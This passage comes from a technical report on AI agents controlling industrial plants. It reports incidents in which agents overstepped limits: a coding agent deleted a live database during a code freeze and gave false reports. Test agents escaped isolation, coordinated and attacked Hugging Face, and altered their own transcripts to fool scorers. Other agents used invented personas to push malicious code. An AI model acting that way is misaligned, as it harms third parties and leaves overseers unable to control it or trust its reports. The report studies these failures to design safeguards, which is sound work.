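A program can check the warning only against evidence from another source, such as a rain gauge, weather radar or a forecast based on different data. Tian and colleagues list several weather websites for live use, but in order of priority, so the second is a backup for the first rather than a check on it.

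The operators can also limit how much water the agent may move because of a warning alone. In the example, a limit of 1,500 cubic metres would have left just enough room in the basin for the cloudburst. If the forecast storm had come instead, the limit would have left the upstream tank with 1,200 cubic metres less free space.

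## Agents that acted outside their instructions

A false warning misled the sewer agent in the last example, but the agent used only permitted commands. Other agents have exceeded their permissions without anyone misleading them.

A random error doesn't depend on the limits around it. If the tank's agent mistakenly sends 28 metres instead of 2.8, the PLC rejects the value, and the next command is probably correct. In purposeful overreach, an agent pursues its task through actions that nobody authorised. "Purposeful" describes how the actions fit together and doesn't imply that the agent has intentions like a person's. For example, the agent may have to raise the level to 2.8 metres before noon when an engineer has lowered the PLC's upper limit to 2.5 for maintenance. It might then look for a way to change the limit, or for another valve that lets water in. A limit that stops nearly all random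 errors may be much less effective against overreach, because the agent keeps searching for actions the limit doesn't block.

Engineers can partly distinguish random errors from autonomous action by counting refused commands. If an agent sends twelve setpoints an hour and random errors cause one in 150 to be refused, chance alone would produce three or more refusals within an hour only about once in two years, so such a cluster probably has another cause. Repeated attempts to send the same value suggest a misreading, while a series of different commands suggests that the agent is trying to get around the limit.

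### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and according to SFist (2025) the agent had also been told to show every proposed change before making it. But it had write access to the live database, and it deleted the data.

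Nothing stopped the agent from deleting Lemkin's data. It isn't clear how long the loss went unnoticed, but Lemkin made it public on 18 July. He said the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and wrongly told him that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly, a blogger, recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback function.

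Deleting the database did not obviously help with the task, so it may have been an ordinary mistake by an agent with too much access rather than overreach. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" doesn't show which it was, because a language model generates an explanation of its conduct in the same way as any other text.

Either way, the freeze existed only as words in the model's input. A database account without permission to delete would have enforced it whatever the model generated. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible" (California Insider, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*). Telling the tank's agent to leave the setpoint alone while a crew is at the hatch would be just as weak a safeguard.

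### An attack on a company outside the test

The clearest case of overreach began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can exploit a given weakness in software and retrieve a hidden value as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it left out the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products in order to measure the models' full ability.

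The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access. They could install software from an internal package server, which they all accessed with the same credentials. Some found ways to leave each other messages on that server, and then to reach the internet through it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the events for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face’s production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

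The two reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the hidden value for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. They broke into another company to look for clues about this check, but OpenAI hadn't built it, so they could have submitted the values and passed.

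The agents often acknowledged in their intermediate text that the attack was outside the task, but being able to state the rule did not keep them from breaking it.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI missed several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company's own account dates them:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring noticed | What followed |
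|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know what the board meant |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights | Staff took it offline and closed the known routes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
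| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July |

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes the agents had used but left the impossible tasks in place. By 8 July agents were back on the internet by a new route. The equivalent in a plant would be closing a maintenance port after an incident but leaving the agent with an order it could not carry out within its limits.

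Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI. Many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

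### Why a lower temperature would not have helped

A lower sampling temperature would have kept the agents closer to their most probable outputs, but training had probably made the unauthorised actions more likely.

One training task required an agent to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface did not let it set the time. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and the automatic scoring rewarded it. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over part of the research model's training.

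Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93 percent of the tasks discussed. By that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

This is a reason to give an agent in a plant an easy way to report that it can't complete a task. An agent that can report "the level cannot reach 2.8 metres under the present limit", and whose developers accept that as a result, has less reason to look for a way around the limit. Short time limits may help for a similar reason. The design by Vyas and Mercangöz stops after a fixed number of attempts, mainly so that a fallback can take over, but this also leaves an agent less time to move from working on the task to trying to get around its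 limits.

In its defence, OpenAI says its products have protections that the test lacked. In its preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the production software and instructions. It also found that a second model that reviews actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the incident, on cases it already knew about. Wijk and colleagues could not check the results because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the incidents in May and the later activity inside OpenAI. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

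### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also altered their own records, making one action look like another, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 percent). The alterations they noticed were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. But more extensive alterations would have been harder to find. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, a method they describe as unreliable, and the same model had taken part in the attack.

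OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts they received from OpenAI. The two accounts may refer to different records.

To reconstruct an agent's decision after a tank overflows, an engineer needs a log of what the agent read and sent. If the agent's own computer writes that log, an agent that exceeds its instructions may be able to change it. A separate device that the agent can't access could record the commands arriving at the PLC, so that the engineer could check the log against them.

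### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour a few weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* compares two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge. AISI ran seven models on the networks, 122 times in all.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people and organisations, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

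Across 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

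The actions began on 25 July. The test itself had no live monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

It would be easy to turn these figures into a failure rate of 8 percent for AI agents. The breakdown by model already makes that average doubtful:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
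|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A different mix of models would have given a different total. Even the zero is uncertain, because 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent in the same test.

The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort. The usual formula for a margin of error would give about 4 to 15 percent, but it assumes that the runs are independent.

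The test made overreach more likely than it is in ordinary use. The challenge was hard and involved hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI says these conditions don't fully explain the overreach, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had what they needed. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents reasoned as if the targets were real.

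None of this shows that agents in a plant would act outside their instructions less often. An agent there might meet fewer obstacles per task but run every day for years. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but these don't give a rate either without a count of the runs that had no incident.

### Why copies of one model fail together

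A plant might try to guard against overreach by having several agents check one another. Suppose three agents review each proposed setpoint, and each misses 5 percent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same one once in 8,000 times. If some share s of each agent's misses comes from a cause that affects all of them at once, the chance is

P = s·q + ((1 − s)·q)^n

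q is each agent's miss rate and n is the number of agents. With q at 0.05 and s at only 0.1, three agents all miss a dangerous setpoint about once in 200 times, which is about 40 times as often as if their misses were independent. Ten agents would all miss it about as often as three, because the first term doesn't depend on n.

These figures are invented, but the Hugging Face case shows how a shared cause can arise. Most of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, so they had learned the same habits in training. Many had the same kind of impossible task. They used one package server with one set of credentials, so a way out that worked for one agent also worked for others. They could also read each other's messages.

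The messages had a large effect. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. If each agent had independently had a one-in-two chance of joining, a share that high would be practically impossible.

The 90 percent figure describes only agents that were already in contact with the group, so it does not mean that nine in ten agents will attack something. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 ever posted on the board. Without the board, many of those agents would probably have failed alone and harmlessly.

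Limits that apply to each agent separately are also weaker when agents can communicate. If a plant allows every agent three attempts at a refused command, a hundred agents that share their results have 300 attempts between them. Some agents in the ExploitGym runs risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A plant with several agents should therefore count refusals across all of them and give them a shared place to write only if their work requires one.

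Sampling at a higher temperature would make the copies' outputs differ but wouldn't remove their shared causes of error. A second model from another company is a better check, but it isn't independent if it reads the same misleading screen. The tank's separate high-level trip shares none of these causes.

### A test plant in Virginia

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported tests of AI models against industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them no engineering documents.

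The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took administrative control of the arm and moved it. The rules required the models to get a person's approval before any physical action, so the arm moved with human permission.

Booz Allen told the models to attack, so the tests measure ability and contain no overreach. They are relevant to overreach only because they show what an agent might manage if it started looking for a way around its limits. The 16 minutes are short compared with the detection times above. AISI responded quickly once it had an alert, but shutting everything down still took an hour.

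The plant's firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor. But the models often found another way. Help Net Security also reports that one model recognised that it could send commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens, which would leave an approver without the evidence needed to decide.

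These findings are preliminary. Help Net Security names no models and doesn't give the number of attempts per objective, so readers can't tell whether a model succeeded once in two attempts or once in fifty. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, also reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection for such systems. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial sites. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the tests, but an independent laboratory should repeat them.

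### What fixed guards did in PLCBench

*PLCBench*, from August 2026, reports the total number of runs, which is missing for Booz Allen's tests. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes. They gave agents network access to one PLC at a time and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full. Five models each made three attempts at all 16 combinations of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

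A program with fixed rules determined the outcome from separate records of the network traffic, the PLC and the process, rather than from the agents' reports. The harmful condition counted as a success only if it lasted for 30 seconds without a break. When the processes ran for an hour with no agent, the condition never arose.

Agents reached the goal in 75 of the 240 runs (31 percent), and at least once in every combination of PLC and process. In 137 runs, an agent changed a value that the control loop used, but in 62 of those it failed to cause lasting harm.

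Fixed guards counteracted the agents in some processes. In a heating process, a trip forced cooling when the temperature rose above 135°C. In another, an automatic response to high levels pushed the tank back towards normal. Across these two processes, agents changed a relevant value in 70 runs and caused a shorter disturbance in 65 of them, but sustained the full harmful condition in only 39.

The guards probably account for some of the difference. These counts can't show how much, because holding several process variables in an unusual state is difficult even without a guard. 39 successes in 70 runs is a poor result for the last protection in a plant. In the heating process, the test counted temperatures above 130°C as harmful, but the trip was set at 135°C. A trip doesn't prevent harm that begins below its limit, so engineers have to set the limit below the point where damage starts, with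 enough margin to allow for delay.

### No confirmed case in a working plant

As of 13 October 2026, there were no publicly confirmed cases of an LLM agent disturbing a working industrial process, either by acting outside its instructions or under an attacker's direction.

Help Net Security lists attacks over the previous six months that caused flooding and loss of pressure at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, and one that shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI. The closest case involving a language model is an intrusion into Mexican government organisations, which the industrial security company Dragos reported in May. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, and the AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way to the control equipment. Dragos found no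 evidence that the attacker reached that equipment.

However, the lack of incidents attributed to AI agents is only weak evidence that none have occurred. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used the devices' ordinary protocols and default passwords, so a controller's records would have looked much the same if a skilled engineer had sent the commands. OpenAI and AISI could identify their agents' actions because they had kept transcripts of the runs. A plant without separate logs for its agent could record such an incident as human error.

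## Operators approving what an AI proposes

In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models needed a person's approval before moving the robotic arm, and the person gave it. An approval step protects a plant only if the approver can tell that a proposal is wrong in time to reject it.

### One approval, second by second

Suppose the tank's agent sets the inlet valve directly, but an operator must approve each command before it takes effect. The level is 2.8 metres and the valve is fully open when the outlet blocks, so the level starts to rise at 10 millimetres a second.

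1. The proposal appears. An alarm at 2.9 metres starts the agent after 10 seconds. The agent takes another 10 to answer, so "close the inlet valve" reaches the screen 20 seconds after the blockage.
2. The operator understands it. They have to notice the message, read it and work out what closing the valve would do to the tank and the pump.
3. The operator compares it with independent evidence. If the level sensor is faulty and the outlet is clear, closing the inlet would slowly drain the tank. A second level sensor or a flow meter on the outlet can settle the question.
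4. The operator decides.
5. The action takes effect. The valve needs 20 seconds to close, and the level rises another 10 centimetres in that time.

Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. Here it is 120 seconds, the time the tank takes to reach 4.0 metres and overflow. To keep the level below the high-level trip at 3.6 metres, the command to close has to go out within 70 seconds. The proposal appears after 20 seconds, which leaves the operator 50 seconds for steps 2 to 4, less than half the process safety time. If a sound review takes 60 seconds, it ends just as the trip shuts off the inflow.

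Review times also vary. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, follow guidance from the US nuclear regulator and treat the time an operator needs as lognormally distributed, with a shape parameter of 0.28. On that assumption, the share of reviews that come too late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(available time / median time) / 0.28 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50 seconds available, the formula gives:

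| Median review time | Reviews that come too late |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 0.7% |
| 30 seconds | 3% |
| 40 seconds | 21% |
| 60 seconds | 74% |

An operator who typically finishes with 10 seconds to spare is still late one time in five. For a hazard this fast, the plant has to rely on automatic protection. Approval suits slower decisions, such as whether to raise the setpoint before noon, which the operator can consider hours ahead.

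However, a proposal can go out of date while the operator is deciding. Suppose that at 12:08, while the pump is drawing 25 litres a second, the agent proposes keeping the valve fully open for another ten minutes. The operator accepts at 12:12, after the heavy draw has ended, and the level begins to rise 5 millimetres a second. Software can prevent this by giving each proposal an expiry time and repeating the error-check when the operator clicks "accept".

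### Automation bias

Operators may accept a bad proposal even when they have enough time to review it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the system hasn't flagged, or to follow wrong advice. For operators approving an AI's proposals, the main risk is following wrong advice.

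In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of experiments, many of them from aviation. They concluded that complacency and bias affect both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them. Their explanation was that people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention.

Later evidence suggests less automation bias among experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

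Operators' motivation seems to matter, but even an operator who cares about the plant may have three other alarms to attend to when an AI's proposal arrives.

Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by counting how often people first judge a case correctly and then switch to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes this measure and reports conflicting earlier findings on time pressure. Researchers haven't settled whether bias increases when operators have only 50 seconds, though it would be reasonable to expect that it does.

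### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups with increasing support. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had advice from an AI system. Everyone dealt with three faults. In the hardest, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

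Sorting the alarms reduced the error rate only in the hardest fault, where participants also took longer to respond. Moving the procedures onto the screen did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three faults. It sped up responses to the easiest fault, but only three of the 31 tests in this comparison were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

The AI system detected a fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure for the situation. It combined a probability model, built partly from expert knowledge, with reinforcement learning, and was not a language model. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator to compare people with and without such advice. In their study of 47 participants, they reported lower perceived workload and better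 awareness of the plant's situation with the advice.

In one experiment, 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision times both fell by 25 percent.

These are good reasons to give operators advice. They don't show how well operators would catch bad advice, because a lower workload can mean either that operators understand the plant more easily or that they have stopped checking.

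### What people did with wrong advice

Some of the clearest evidence on how people handle wrong AI advice comes from outside industrial control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a proposal on an approval screen also takes extra effort, because the operator has to find a reason and an alternative, whereas accepting it usually takes one click.

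People can also trust a system too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants received advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They estimated that it was right less than 60 percent of the time, and often kept their own answers. Their final answers were right 64 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. In a plant, the same distrust would lead operators to reject sound proposals and run the process on its fallback more than necessary.

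Wrong advice was common in both this experiment and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions. The medical researchers gave each participant nine correct and three incorrect recommendations, so that there were enough errors to study but not so many that participants would distrust the system. A control-room operator would see bad proposals much less often and probably wouldn't expect the next one to be wrong.

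### Approving a coding agent's commands

A closer comparison is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

People may be right to approve most commands, since most are harmless. To test whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran this command, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check based on a language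 model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent to a control room:

- The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake would not have damaged anything of theirs. Plant operators may be hurt by their mistakes, and have to answer for them.
- Operators train on one plant and know its normal values. A tester sees unfamiliar code.
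- Programmers may face hundreds of requests a day, often in the middle of other work. A plant can design its approval step to ask less often.

Some of these differences might be small. An agent that proposes a setpoint every five minutes makes 50 requests in just over four hours, well within one shift. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approvals with its automatic check. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

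### A day with 288 proposals

The agent in the earlier calculation makes 288 proposals a day, of which 10 percent are bad. The automatic check misses 5 percent of the bad ones, so about 1.4 a day reach the operator, along with about 259 good ones. An operator who takes a minute over each proposal spends more than four hours a day reviewing them and finds about one bad proposal in every 180.

| Share of these bad proposals the operator catches | Carried out per day | Carried out per year |
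|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.43 | about 160 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 1.24 | about 450 |
| None: the operator accepts everything | 1.44 | about 530 |

A careful operator stops 70 percent of the AI's bad proposals but still approves about three a week. An operator who approves everything provides no protection and only adds a delay and a name in the log.

It is tempting to get the first row by multiplying two miss rates, 5 percent for the check and 30 percent for the operator. The correct formula is

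P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(operator misses, given that the check missed)

The second factor equals the operator's general miss rate only if the errors that get past the check are as easy for the operator to find as the others, and they may well be harder. For example, a stuck level sensor misleads both the digital twin and an operator who sees only the sensor's reading. An operator who catches 70 percent of all bad proposals might catch only obvious ones that the check would have stopped anyway.

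Anthropic's test allows a rare look at this overlap, because the company compared the testers and the automatic check on the same 1,053 commands:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. If the testers and the check had missed errors independently, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they rejected only 6. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that were especially hard to spot could account for much of the gap, but those are the commands a second safeguard is meant to stop.

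The operator should therefore have information that the check lacks, such as a second sensor's reading or a radio report from the crew at the hatch.

### Designs meant to improve approvals

The most direct remedy is to ask operators for approval less often. In a survey report for the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation, Michael Hoffman recommends automatic checks on every value an AI sends and human approval only for safety-related changes. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) lists the automatic checks: reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the speed of change and flag anything outside the normal operating range.

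On the tank, the software could let the agent move the setpoint by up to 10 centimetres and send larger changes to the operator. If one proposal in 20 exceeds that limit, the operator gets 13 a day and can spend five minutes on each. The software has to measure the 10 centimetres from the planned setpoint, because measuring from the last accepted one could let the setpoint drift in small steps, as it did in Rosenthal's column.

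Anthropic's figures give this idea some support. Users rejected 3 percent of requests to run single commands but 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may have read the plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just because they wanted something different.

Before adding an approval step, some plants would have to find out which of their AI systems need one. In the SANS survey, 26 percent of working AI systems could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents didn't know whether another 26 percent could.

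Independent measurements help most if they are easy to see. People correct fewer errors when correcting them takes effort, so the second sensor's reading should appear next to the proposal. The agent's own explanation needs more caution, because a language model can write a convincing reason for a bad setpoint. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic check reads, so that they can't lead the check to a wrong decision. In its tests, the check did worse when it received the agent's messages and tool results. These tests didn't address whether operators would also decide better without the explanation.

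Another approach makes people think before they see the answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that prompt people to reflect on a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so plant operators might look for ways around them. One version would have the operator enter a setpoint before the software shows the agent's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this order to study reliance on advice. Its participants first identify an aircraft, then decide whether to change their answer after seeing the advice. This method would work for the noon setpoint but not for a blocked outlet.

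A plant can also test whether operators read proposals by inserting some that are known to be bad, much as airports show X-ray screeners images of fictitious weapons. The software must block these proposals even if the operator approves them. Without such tests, the plant can't easily tell whether an operator who accepts 99 percent of proposals is reading them and finding 99 percent good, or not reading them at all. If an operator catches 70 percent of the test proposals, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 days at one test a day.

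The measurement covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert. Operators who know that tests are coming will probably also look harder, which is welcome but changes the behaviour being measured.

None of these designs helps if the plant accepts an approval from the wrong person. According to Help Net Security, staff often approve changes in the field by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at site personnel. An approval should therefore need a login or a callback to a known number.

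Most of this evidence comes from outside industrial control. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in computer network operations. The evidence was fairly strong for systems that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for those that change configurations.

### A proposed gate for nuclear control rooms

In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed NuHF-Claw, software that decides when an operator must approve an action. One part translates written procedures into the sequence of buttons and screens an operator would use. Another simulates the operator's perception, memory and movements to predict workload and the time required. A third uses a language model to estimate the probability of human error.

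A "governance safety gate" combines these estimates. At low risk, the software may help the operator find the right screen. At high risk, it can only explain the dangers and suggest actions, each of which the operator has to approve.

This arrangement keeps the AI from acting alone when the situation is dangerous. But one sign of high risk is a prediction that the operator is overloaded, and that same operator must then make a careful decision. A second operator or an automatic safe state would be better in such cases. The language-model component also takes up to 150 seconds for a complex situation, which is longer than the tank's process safety time.

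Xiao and colleagues tested parts of the system on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, where graduate students in nuclear science carried out shutdown procedures. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. Each worked for 20 to 40 minutes and the total was about three hours, which fits six students better than three. The researchers report that the predicted times closely matched the recorded ones and that the predicted workload agreed with the students' questionnaires.

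The students also marked each step on a paper card before and after doing it, and they skipped no steps. Since they all used the card, nobody knows how many they would have skipped without it.

The results describe no case in which the gate or a student had to stop an unsafe AI recommendation, although the abstract presents the experiments as showing that the framework can constrain such recommendations. So far, the experiments support only the framework's predictions of time and workload, and they involved only a handful of students.

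### When the operator has to take over

Manual fallbacks, such as the one for Yokogawa's distillation column, have a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over in the situations the automation can't manage, which tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge also noted that even motivated people can't watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens. Practice also matters for approvals, because an operator who has adjusted the column by hand has a sense of which setpoint looks wrong.

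Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Approving an AI's proposals depends mostly on mental tasks like these.

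Few industrial sites are confident that they could run for long without their central control systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that in SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), 15 percent of 696 respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable of this, and 40 percent did not know.

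The survey measured opinions, not skill, and 48 hours of manual operation also depends on having enough staff and working local controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes the respondents as IT and security professionals, some of whom may not know what the operators can do. Among those who gave an answer, the share was about one in four. The figure also does not show whether AI has weakened manual skills.

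More organisations have a plan for manual operation than are confident they could use it. An earlier SANS Institute survey found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The 2026 report recommends testing such plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. According to the security leaders surveyed, only 58 percent of exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part.

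## What functional safety standards require as proof

Engineers who install a high-level trip have to show that it will work, partly by calculating its probability of failure. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the proof required. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

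### The tank's trip as a safety function

Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes two types of requirement for a safety function. The first is what the function must do, which here is to close the shut-off valve when the level reaches 3.6 metres, soon enough to prevent an overflow. The second is how likely it must be to do so when needed. The standards grade that probability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), which the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists in its documentation.

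| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

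A demand is a time when the trip has to act. The middle column applies when demands occur no more than once a year.

A fault in the trip's level sensor, logic unit or valve can go unnoticed until the next test. Suppose such hidden faults occur at rates of 0.006 a year in the sensor, 0.001 in the logic unit and 0.013 in the valve, or 0.02 in total. If staff test the whole trip once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

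PFD ≈ λ·τ/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and τ is the time between tests. This is at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing every six months halves the figure to 0.005, which is within the SIL 2 range.

The number alone does not qualify the trip for its safety integrity level. ABB, which makes control and safety equipment, advises that engineers must also consider architectural constraints, such as whether the trip still works after one part fails, and systematic capability, which covers the measures taken against design mistakes.

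### Errors without a broken part

IEC 61508 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time, when a part degrades. For example, the spring in the trip's valve corrodes until the valve no longer closes. Across many similar valves, these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in the calculation above.

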